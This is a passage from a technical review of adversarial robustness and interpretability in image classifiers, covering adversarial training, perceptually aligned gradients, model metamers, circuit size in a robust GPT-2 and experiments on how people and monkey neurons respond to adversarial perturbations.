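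A classifier can clearly be sensitive to small perturbations without superposition. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s was very easy to fool, even though it represents only one quantity and so has no other feature to interfere with it. In Ilyas and colleagues' example with two measurements, the classifier is sensitive because it relies on a measurement that is accurate but easy to change. It would remain sensitive however many dimensions it had.

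In many networks, features have to share dimensions in at least one layer. Stevinson and colleagues note that ResNet-18 calculates scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a representation with 512 dimensions. Llama 3 8B, a language model, chooses among more than 128,000 pieces of text using 4,096 dimensions. But not every network packs features closely. In networks trained to sort or reverse short sequences, Bereska and colleagues never found more than about one effective feature per unit, even when they compressed the networks to the point of failure. They suspect that these tasks use most features all the time, so sharing dimensions would cause constant interference.

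### Concepts that are present but hard to read

If superposition causes a layer's sensitivity, that sensitivity is poor evidence that the layer lacks human concepts. A layer could represent "wheel" as a direction, with readings that are nearly correct on ordinary photographs and that the network uses to recognise cars. A perturbation that slightly activates hundreds of unrelated features could still raise the "wheel" reading in a picture of a bird. The argument from small perturbations assumes that a layer representing human concepts must respond similarly whenever the same concepts apply. With superposition, a layer could respond differently in such cases and still represent the concepts, provided that representing a concept does not require correct readings on every possible input.

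This account would weaken the unit claim, because there are more features than units and each unit helps represent several of them. The direction claim could still be true. On ordinary images, Freiesleben's coactivation condition would hold approximately, with interference between features causing the error. Under attack, the condition would fail, and both the researcher and the network's later layers would misread the feature, since they read it in much the same way.

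Such a concept is difficult to read even for someone who knows its direction. In the example with wheels and beaks, the best linear probe can account for only half of the variation in "wheel", no matter how rare the two features are. Setting negative values to 0 recovers it almost perfectly when both are rare. A poor result from a linear probe therefore does not prove that a concept is absent. Shi and colleagues describe a similar gap in larger layers. For one linear map to read every combination of k active features, the number of dimensions has to grow almost as fast as the square of k. Growth roughly in proportion to k is enough for a method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations.

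If the directions of three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another and all three features are equally active, they cancel out and the representation is 0, the same as when none is active. Even the best method cannot distinguish these two cases from the activations alone. Ordinary inputs rarely cause this because few features are active at once, but an attacker can deliberately activate many. For some perturbed inputs, the layer may therefore lack the information needed to tell which features are active.

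Features in superposition also need not be concepts that people use. In the toy models they are numbers, and Elhage and colleagues deliberately allow for features that people might not understand. A layer could pack features for wheels and beaks together with thousands of faint patterns that have no names. Evidence that some features are human concepts has to come from other work, such as the experiments on ordinary images in which removing a unit that matched waterfalls made a network worse at recognising them.

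## Does training against perturbations give features that people can understand?

If a layer represents wheels and beaks alongside thousands of patterns that people can't name, removing those patterns during training would make the layer easier to understand. Adversarial training might remove them, because it penalises a network for relying on anything that a small perturbation can reverse. Pictures made from robust models look far more meaningful than those made from standard models, but it is harder to show that people can understand the features behind them.

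### How adversarial training changes what a network learns

Adversarial training aims to make the average worst-case loss as small as possible:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so the procedure alternates between the maximum and the minimum:

1. Take a batch of training images and give each one a random perturbation within the budget.
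2. Keep the weights fixed and use projected gradient descent to change each perturbation so that the loss rises.
3. Keep the perturbations fixed and adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss on the perturbed images, using their true labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used seven gradient steps per image and an L2 limit of 3 on each perturbation. For a photograph with 150,528 values, this limit is equivalent to changing every value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

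In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial task that shows which features survive training against perturbations. The task has two classes, +1 and −1. The first measurement of each input equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other measurements has a standard deviation of 1 and an average just on the correct side of zero. If there are 10,000 of them and each average is 0.03 away from zero, each one alone predicts the label barely better than guessing, but their mean has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

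A standard classifier therefore relies on the weak measurements. An attacker who can change each measurement by up to 0.06 (an L∞ limit) can shift all the weak ones towards the wrong class, so that their mean has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot reverse the sign of the first measurement, which is always 1 or −1.

If the classifier computes a weighted sum w · x, its worst-case score for the correct class follows from Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account:

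y(w · x) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

On average, a weight of 1 on the first measurement adds 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84 to this score, while a weight of 1 on a weak measurement adds 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03. Adversarial training therefore gives the weak measurements no weight. The resulting classifier is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

No classifier can be both highly accurate and robust in this task. After the attack, a typical member of class +1 has a first measurement of +1 and weak measurements that average −0.03. An ordinary member of class −1 looks exactly like this if its first measurement is misleading, so a classifier that gets one of them right gets the other wrong. Misleading inputs make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, and therefore at most a fifth of the attacked typical inputs right. Its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

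This conflict comes from the task itself, so more training data would not remove it. Photographs might not have the same structure, but robust models of photographs do lose accuracy. The table gives results for the networks Engstrom and colleagues trained.

| Data and network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet, standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
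| Restricted ImageNet, robust | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet, robust | 57.90% | 35.16% |

More recent robust models lose less accuracy, but they are still less accurate than standard models. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when they trained on few images, most clearly for handwritten digits, but lowered it when they used the whole dataset.

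### Gradients that look like objects

The gradient of the loss has one number for each pixel value, so researchers can display it as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues did this for digits, CIFAR-10 images and photographs, only limiting extreme values and rescaling. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of networks trained against perturbations followed edges and other parts of the object that people would consider relevant.

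The researchers also attacked the networks with perturbations much larger than those used in training. The altered picture looked like a noisy version of the original for a standard network, but often looked like a member of another class for a robust one. Blending the original with the altered picture produced a fairly plausible transition between the two classes. The researchers judged all these pictures by eye and described the gradient experiments as "only exploratory".

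Their explanation is that people ignore small perturbations, so a network that also ignores them is more like human vision in this respect. This makes the result plausible but does not guarantee it, because a network could ignore the same perturbations as people and still base its answers on something else.

Other researchers named the effect *perceptually aligned gradients*. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found it in networks made robust by *randomised smoothing*, which averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of the input. The effect is therefore not limited to adversarial training.

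#### Why the gradients look meaningful

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer a geometric explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Most lists of 150,528 pixel values look like static, and natural images occupy only a thin surface, or *manifold*, in the space of all such lists. A small step along the manifold produces another natural-looking picture, for instance one with a slightly longer ear, while a step off it adds something that natural pictures do not contain.

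The gradient at any image can be split into a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it. For tiny random noise, the average squared change in the output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. The share of this change caused by off-manifold noise is therefore

‖off-manifold part‖² / ‖whole gradient‖².

Suppose the part of a network's gradient along the manifold of natural pictures has length 3, and the part off the manifold has length 4. The off-manifold part then makes up 16/25, or 64%, of the gradient's squared length. If training reduces that part to length 1, its share falls to 1/10, or 10%. The gradient of a network that is relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise must therefore lie mostly along the manifold, so it resembles a change between natural pictures.

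Adversarial training does not distinguish between the two parts, but Srinivas and colleagues suggest why it mainly shrinks the off-manifold one. A network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell classes apart, but it can lose sensitivity to off-manifold noise without making more mistakes on ordinary images. They have not rigorously proved this for deep networks.

The account was tested on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several methods and degrees of robustness, using an autoencoder to estimate the manifold. As training put more weight on robustness, the networks first became less sensitive to off-manifold noise, while their sensitivity along the manifold barely changed. With still more weight, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply. Gradients were most aligned at an intermediate level of robustness and less aligned beyond it, so more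 robustness does not always make a network's gradients look more meaningful.

In this experiment, the researchers measured alignment without human judges, by comparing each gradient with the output of a diffusion model, which indicates how to change a picture to make it more typical of the training images. Their similarity measure, LPIPS, compares the activations that two pictures produce in AlexNet. It agrees well with human judgements of ordinary images, but here they applied it to pictures of gradients.

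#### Training for aligned gradients directly

If aligned gradients and robustness are closely linked, training for the first might produce the second. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without showing the network any perturbed images. They added a term to the ordinary loss that rewards the gradient of each class score for pointing in a chosen direction g:

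L(θ, x, y) + λ · Σ [1 − cos(∇ₓf_c(x), g(x, c))], summed over every class c.

Here f_c is the score for class c, cos is cosine similarity, and λ weights the new term. A simple choice of g points from the current image to the average training image of class c. A more elaborate choice uses a diffusion model to estimate which changes would make the image more typical of that class. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

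| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 | Robust accuracy, L∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients aimed at the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Increasing λ made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust, so the link between the two seems to run in both directions. But a target does not have to capture much about a class to help. When Ganz and colleagues trained all the gradients for a class to align with one arbitrary photograph of that class, robust accuracy still reached 46.63% under the L2 budget. This makes it less likely that the networks became robust by learning the concepts people use.

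#### What a gradient cannot show

A picture that looks right may not describe the network well. Srinivas and colleagues point out that judging explanations by their visual quality has led researchers to adopt methods that produce striking pictures regardless of how the model behaves. The raw gradient of a robust model avoids this problem because it is calculated only from the model. But it describes only how the output responds to tiny changes around one image. An outline of a dog in the gradient shows that pixels near the outline affect the output, but it doesn't show whether the network treats them as an ear, a texture or a boundary between light and dark.

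The gradient with respect to the pixels depends only on how the network's output varies with its input. Two networks that give identical outputs for every image have identical gradients, even if one has a clear ear detector and the other spreads the same calculation over hundreds of units. A gradient that lines up with features people recognise is therefore evidence about the behaviour of the whole network, but only indirect evidence about the concepts in its layers.

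### Turning representations back into pictures

Engstrom and colleagues examined a layer directly, by converting its activations back into a picture. The method, called *inversion*, starts from a picture x₁, which can be a photograph or random noise. It changes the pixels until the last hidden layer's representation, R, is as close as possible to that of a target photograph x₂, by minimising

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂.

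Ilyas and colleagues built their filtered training images in the same way. Sabour and colleagues also matched one picture's representation to another's, but with a tight limit on the perturbation. Here the limit is loose enough for the search to redraw the whole picture. With a standard network, the result usually still looks like the starting picture, even though its representation is nearly the same as the target's. With a robust network, the result looks like the target whatever the starting picture was. It is not an exact copy, but the target's main features are recognisable.

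Engstrom and colleagues could closely match the target's representation in a robust network only when they allowed δ to be much larger than the small perturbations the network was trained to resist. Inversion also worked for photographs of classes missing from the training data and for some artificial patterns. The layer had evidently kept general visual information, not only what it needed to tell the training classes apart.

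#### Viewing and adding single features

The constraints that make activation maximisation's pictures readable also make it hard to tell whether a recognisable shape comes from the network or from the constraints. Engstrom and colleagues generated pictures without these constraints. The pictures from standard networks were mostly meaningless. In robust networks, maximising a unit's activation tended to produce the same recognisable pattern from different starting pictures, and that pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

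The same search can edit a photograph if it starts from one. It raises the activation of one unit and stops as soon as that unit is the most active in the layer. By then the photograph is still recognisable but has acquired the unit's pattern. One unit added stripes, and another added red limbs.

These results support the unit claim for robust networks more strongly than similar pictures do for standard ones. However, the researchers named the units by looking at the pictures, and Geirhos and colleagues proved that one can infer little about a unit's weaker activations from its strongest ones. The edits also show only what raises a unit's activation. To show that the "stripes" unit meets Freiesleben's functional-role condition, researchers would have to remove it.

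### Asking people to recognise model metamers

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used a controlled experiment instead of judgement by eye. In the study of human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to people, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. A *model metamer* is a picture that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph in one layer of a network.

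The researchers started from noise and changed the pixels over 24,000 steps to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A is the list of activations for the photograph and A′ the list for the metamer. They used a picture only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of random pairs did, and if the network gave both the same label. In the networks they tested, matching one layer closely also matches all later ones, because the later layers receive the same information. Earlier layers may still respond differently.

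If a layer discards only details that people also disregard when recognising objects, people should recognise its metamers. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog", "chair" or "airplane". Guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory test of the same task, people recognised about 89% of ordinary photographs.

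| Type of vision network | How well people recognised its metamers |
|---|---|
| Standard, trained on labels | Early layers: usually fully. Latest layers: near chance |
| Trained without labels | Falling towards chance in the final layers, though some networks did better in the middle |
| Trained to rely less on texture | About as poorly as for standard networks |
| Adversarially trained | Late layers: clearly better than for standard networks, but still below ordinary photographs |
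| Trained on random perturbations of the same size | Without the improvement from adversarial training |

Many late-layer metamers of standard networks looked like noise, and participants' wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. The networks still classified these images correctly. Networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results. Making a standard AlexNet's metamers smoother helped people recognise them, but adversarial training helped more.

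Adversarial training brings late layers closer to human recognition, but a large gap remains. The benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because people choosing among 16 categories can guess correctly from a badly distorted picture.

#### Robustness is only half of the match

Adversarial examples and metamers show opposite mismatches between networks and human perception. An adversarial example looks the same as the original to people but changes the network's response, whereas a late-layer metamer has the same late-layer representation as the original but looks different to people. Fixing one mismatch need not fix the other. For example, a network that gave every picture the same representation would be perfectly robust to perturbations, but noise would be a metamer of every photograph.

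Feather and colleagues found that, across 26 vision networks, more robust networks tended to have more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.73), but most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. People recognised metamers much better from the version that filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution than from the version whose first stage was modelled on the primate visual cortex. Something about adversarial training seems to make metamers more recognisable, but the amount of robustness it produces does not predict the size of the improvement.

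The argument from small perturbations covers only the first mismatch, in which a layer responds differently to pictures that show the same things. Metamers are a separate problem for the claim that layers hold human concepts. If a late layer responds to noise exactly as it responds to a dog, its supposed dog features are active when people see no dog. Freiesleben's coactivation condition then fails, even though nobody tried to cause an error.

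#### How typical are unrecognisable metamers?

The unrecognisable metamers mostly reflect quirks of individual networks. Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50, but recognised those of adversarially trained networks more often. Across layers and networks, people and other networks tended to recognise the same metamers. This suggests that adversarial training removes some of these quirks.

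*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this reading. It confirms that metamers made from the late layers of a single network are unrecognisable, but finds that metamers made to match several networks at once can look natural and recognisable. Menn and colleagues got a similar effect by averaging perturbations over many networks.

A network also has many metamers for each photograph, and a search that starts from noise may find unusual ones. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches instead for pictures that differ as much as possible from the original but produce nearly the same response in a layer. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these pictures far more often than they recognised metamers. This comparison tested only networks, so it does not show that people would do equally well. It does suggest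 that late layers are insensitive both to changes that turn the object into noise and to some changes that leave it recognisable.

### Whether the network inside is simpler

Clearer pictures do not necessarily mean that a network is easier to take apart. According to the common picture of the layers, each stage has its own job, from edges to parts to objects. Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues, in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, found that robust networks fit this picture less well. They compared layers with *centred kernel alignment*, a score that is 1 if two layers arrange a set of images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if their arrangements are unrelated:

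‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

Each row of X lists one layer's activations for an image, and the same row of Y lists another layer's activations for that image. The researchers first subtract each unit's average from its activations. The symbol ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

In standard networks, a layer resembled its neighbours but not distant layers, whereas in robust networks even layers far apart were similar. Larger training budgets strengthened this effect, and making the network ten times as wide barely changed it. Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that the layers of robust networks are less specialised. This makes it less useful to ask which layer turns edges into wheels, though it does not make any particular feature harder to understand.

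They also found a clear benefit in robust networks, whose representations of perturbed and original images stayed very similar until roughly the last ten layers. Dong and colleagues had aimed for the same result with their consistency training.

#### Counting the connections behind a behaviour

Another measure of simplicity is how much of a network someone would have to study to explain one thing it does. Researchers call that part a *circuit*. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared circuits in standard and robust versions of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights. Both versions started from the same trained model and were trained further on the same text. Words cannot be changed slightly, so the adversarial training perturbed the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text inside the model.

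The main task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to" with the right name. Both models were more than 99% accurate, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain a difference between their circuits.

The robust model had simpler representations than the standard model. A sparse autoencoder of the same size reconstructed its activations with 2.65% less error and had 1,196 features active at the relevant words, compared with 1,612 for the standard model. This agrees with the earlier evidence that robust models can have less superposition.

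To find the circuits, Elimadi ranked the model's 32,491 connections by their estimated importance to the task. The highest-ranked connections kept their normal values, while all the others received values from a sentence with the names swapped. *Faithfulness* measures how much of the original behaviour remains:

F = (Y_circuit − Y_swapped) / (Y_original − Y_swapped).

Y is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. If Y is 4 in the original model, −4 when every connection carries swapped values, and 3.2 with only the circuit intact, then F = 7.2/8 = 90%. The table shows the smallest tested number of connections that reached each level.

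| Faithfulness | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Simpler representations therefore came with a smaller circuit only when the circuit had to reproduce the behaviour almost completely. A circuit that reproduced it only roughly needed at least as many connections in the robust model as in the standard one. Elimadi counts a circuit as faithful only at 85% or above, so the result favours robust models more than the first row suggests. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in three other robust models that passed the study's checks, and in a pair of models trained on different text.

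The ties may hide differences because the tested sizes were far apart. The study also covers only one small language model, and the two versions were equally good on only one task. On a second task, choosing a later year than the one in the prompt, the robust model performed worse, so a smaller circuit there could reflect weaker ability.

### Measuring whether people understand

A circuit of 1,000 connections is easier to study than one of 4,000, but nobody in Elimadi's experiment tried to explain either. Among the studies of robust models described here, only Feather and colleagues tested people. They asked participants to recognize what a picture showed, but not to explain what a unit responds to or why the network gave an answer.

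Someone could recognise a dog in every metamer of a layer without knowing whether the network relied on its ears, its fur or the grass behind it. A test of understanding would have to measure how well people predict the network's behaviour. Participants could study pictures made to activate one unit and then choose which of two new photographs activates it more, or study an explanation of the network and predict its output for an altered photograph. If people made better predictions for robust models than for equally accurate standard ones, that would be evidence that adversarial training makes features easier to understand as well as easier to recognise.

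## Are people and animals unmoved by the same perturbations?

The second step of the argument from small perturbations is that a tiny perturbation does not change which concepts apply to an input. Researchers usually justify this by looking at a perturbed picture and seeing the same object as before, but a perturbation could affect people without their noticing. This is difficult to test because nobody can calculate a gradient for a brain. Experimenters therefore make perturbations with artificial networks and check whether these also affect people, just as perturbations made for one network often affect others.

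### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, each followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns. Participants chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They designed each perturbation to push ten networks towards the wrong label, and added a first stage to the networks that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations had an L∞ limit of 32/255, large enough to see but generally too small to change what people with unlimited time think the picture shows.

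A perturbation might cause mistakes just by making the picture less clear. To control for this, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which removed almost all of its effect on networks. The table shows how many participants were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than in each comparison condition.

| Pair of labels | Participants | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the upside-down perturbation |
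|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In another condition, neither label was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". With a perturbation budget of 40/255, they chose the attack's target more than half the time for all three pairs. Loss of clarity alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other, so the perturbations must have carried some information about the target.

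The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) estimates that, for an experiment with the same design and number of participants, the perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. The researchers also gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. The error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control, but the researchers note that the perturbation may simply have covered useful parts of the picture.

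### Small biases without time pressure

To test smaller perturbations, Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to compare two versions of the same photograph, with no time limit. In one experiment with 389 participants, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to choose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. The L∞ budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255.

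Participants chose the version that the networks favoured about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Even with a perturbation size of 2/255, they did so 52% of the time, a statistically reliable difference from 50%. The preferred picture depended on the question, so participants cannot simply have been choosing the sharper or more distorted one. Two related experiments, with 389 and 396 people, also found small biases in the direction the networks predicted.

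These results refute the idea that such perturbations are meaningless noise to people. They do not refute step 2, which is a weaker claim. An omelette that looks very slightly more like a cat is still an omelette, and people made few mistakes when they classified single perturbed pictures, even at 16/255.

Another 396 people compared perturbations from a vision transformer and a convolutional network, and judged the transformer's pictures closer to the target class 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The transformer's perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges, although the correlation was weak (0.16).

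### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) instead told people that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess its labels. Each picture stayed on the screen until the participant responded. Many of the pictures were nonsense patterns that networks confidently label as objects, so they were not perturbed photographs. Other experiments used altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading textures.

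In the headline result, 88% of participants who chose from 48 labels agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that chance means one match in 48 pictures, so someone with two matches counted as agreeing. Half of the people with exactly one match were also counted. By this method, about 45% of participants would have "agreed" with the machine if they had all chosen labels at random. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which people and the machine chose the same label.

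| Pictures | People analysed | Labels to choose from | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense patterns | 185 | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Nonsense patterns | 161 | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Digits with up to 14% of pixels altered | 164 | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise | 195 | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading textures | 368 | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement was above chance throughout but was often low. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using superficial cues such as colour to rule out unlikely labels, so they showed 200 people ten of the nonsense patterns with four labels each. With randomly chosen alternatives, average agreement was 49.8%. When the alternatives shared the visible cue, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For an orange curve that a network had classified as "volcano", for example, these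 alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". In another experiment, people matched noise-like pictures to the networks' labels no better than chance.

Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known perturbed panda. They argue that this may reflect the limits of human eyesight rather than a difference in concepts, since some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on a screen. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because networks also make mistakes after changes that people can easily see, such as a different colour or pose, and because the same method can produce some pictures that people can decipher and others that they cannot.

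Both sides may be right about different pictures. The limits of eyesight could explain why people miss a change of less than one brightness step, but not why they ignore a pattern they can see. And even if people can guess that a machine classified a 4 as a 7, the digit may not look like a 7 to them.

### Recognisable shapes in averaged perturbations

Perturbations can also contain shapes that people recognise, as Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) showed by averaging perturbations over many networks. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, they also tested whether these shapes help to fool networks.

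They split each averaged perturbation into the part inside the object's outline and the part in the background, and changed every colour value in the chosen part by 0.02. Perturbing only the object reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack method, while perturbing only the background reduced it to between 61% and 69%. The objects covered less area than the backgrounds, so the larger effect of perturbing them was not due to area.

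This suggests that the attacks work largely by changing the object itself. It does not prove that the recognisable shape is what fools the networks, because the area inside the outline could also contain patterns that people cannot recognise.

Attacks aimed at a specific wrong label sometimes added features of the new class instead of weakening the shape of the original object. A Siamese cat perturbed towards "tiger" gained orange fur and stronger stripes, and a hen perturbed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. This worked best for similar classes. With dissimilar classes, such as a car and a snake, networks can turn one into the other in many different ways, and averaging tends to cancel these out.

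The shapes also appeared, though less clearly, when the researchers left out the random noise they normally added to each copy of the picture, so the noise did not create the shapes. They may have helped bias people's choices in the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues.

### Perturbations that change what people see

Perturbations made for robust models are often recognisable without averaging. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used such models in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* to look for perturbations that would change how people categorise pictures. Their 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine categories, such as "dog", "bird" or "crab".

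The largest L2 budget in the main analysis was 30, which for pictures of this size amounts to changing every colour value by about 20 of its 255 steps. The L2 distance between two unrelated ImageNet photographs is typically about 130, and random noise with an L2 size of 30 does not stop people recognising objects. Perturbations of this size from a standard network also had very little effect on people.

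With a robust model, by contrast, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular new category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph of the new category within the same limit on perturbation size had no such effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief viewing alone does not explain the errors.

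The perturbations may have fooled people, or they may have turned the pictures into pictures of something else. If most people now see a bird instead of a dog, the true label may have changed to "bird". The budget was also large. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, cite earlier work showing that an L2 budget above 20 is enough to paste a new object into a picture. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues therefore does not refute step 2 for tiny perturbations, but it shows that people's answers can be much less stable than their responses to random noise suggest.

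Weaker evidence suggests the same problem at a standard budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a robust classifier for CIFAR-100's tiny images. The perturbations that fooled the classifier, within an L∞ budget of 8/255, quite often changed how the images looked to people too. This was an informal observation, not an experiment with participants. If it is correct, robustness tests count some reasonable answers as errors.

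### Neurons in monkey visual cortex

Guo and colleagues tested step 2 by recording from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex. Each site picked up the activity of a small group of neurons. The inferior temporal cortex is the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects and corresponds loosely to the last hidden layer of a classifier.

They fitted a robust network to predict each site's response to a picture, used it to design perturbations, and showed these to the monkey for 100 milliseconds each. They then retrained the network on the measured responses and repeated the process over six days. For a site with response r(x) to picture x, they defined sensitivity as

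average over pictures of [max over δ of |r(x) − r(x + δ)|] / σ.

The perturbation δ has a limited L2 norm. σ is how much the site's response normally varies across unperturbed pictures, and dividing by it makes it fair to compare neurons with artificial units.

The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of two robust networks. The sites' true sensitivity could be higher, because the researchers had full access to the artificial networks but only an approximate model of the monkey's neurons.

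Some of these perturbations were too small for people to see. Fifty people judged whether two briefly shown pictures were identical, with perturbations limited to an L2 budget of 1, which is a smaller change than turning one pixel from black to white. They were right 51% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Perturbations with the same budget measurably changed the responses of the monkey's neurons.

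Slightly larger perturbations overturned the sites' apparent preferences. One site responded weakly to dogs, but a perturbation of length 2.5 raised its response to a dog picture to the level of its preferred category. Across 17 sites, the perturbation needed to do this had an average length of about 4. At length 10, the sites responded more strongly than they did to any natural category, although the perturbed pictures usually did not look like the sites' preferred categories.

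The "bird head" unit in VGG-16 behaved in much the same way, and Guo and colleagues' conclusion about single neurons is similar to Dong and colleagues' conclusion about units. If this kind of sensitivity showed that a whole system has no concepts, it would also show that monkeys have none, and probably that people have none.

Animals' behaviour may be more stable than their individual neurons. Guo and colleagues suggest either that primate vision is less robust than it seems, or that later processing corrects errors at single sites. Gaziv and colleagues found some support for the first explanation, but they needed perturbation budgets far above 4 to change most people's answers, so the second remains possible. The monkey perturbations were also designed to affect one site at a time, and recognition probably depends on many.

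Robust networks can be about as sensitive to perturbations as monkeys and still represent pictures differently. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares, image by image, how monkey visual areas and networks separate categories. Nine robust networks had an average correlation of 0.27 with the monkeys, slightly lower than that of other networks. Similarly trained robust networks had a correlation of 0.69 with one another.

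### Where people and networks divide categories

Two recent studies tested whether people and networks have the same boundaries between categories. Both used newly generated pictures instead of small perturbations. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits that lay on the boundary between two labels for a network, or that two networks labelled differently. In 116,715 trials, 246 people labelled these pictures as digits from 0 to 9. People also disagreed about more than half of the pictures, but a standard network's uncertainty about a picture hardly predicted people's uncertainty (a correlation of 0.08). Further training on people's answers raised the correlation to 0.74.

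In the other study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers of ImageNet photographs confidently disagreed. One might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people chose between the same two labels, with no time limit.

The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Since the two classifiers always gave opposite answers, their average had to be close to 50%. But none of the four did clearly better than the others, even though people largely agreed with each other. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

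A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people. Robust models therefore share some of people's category boundaries, but resisting small perturbations does not guarantee that they share the rest.

### How large is the gap?

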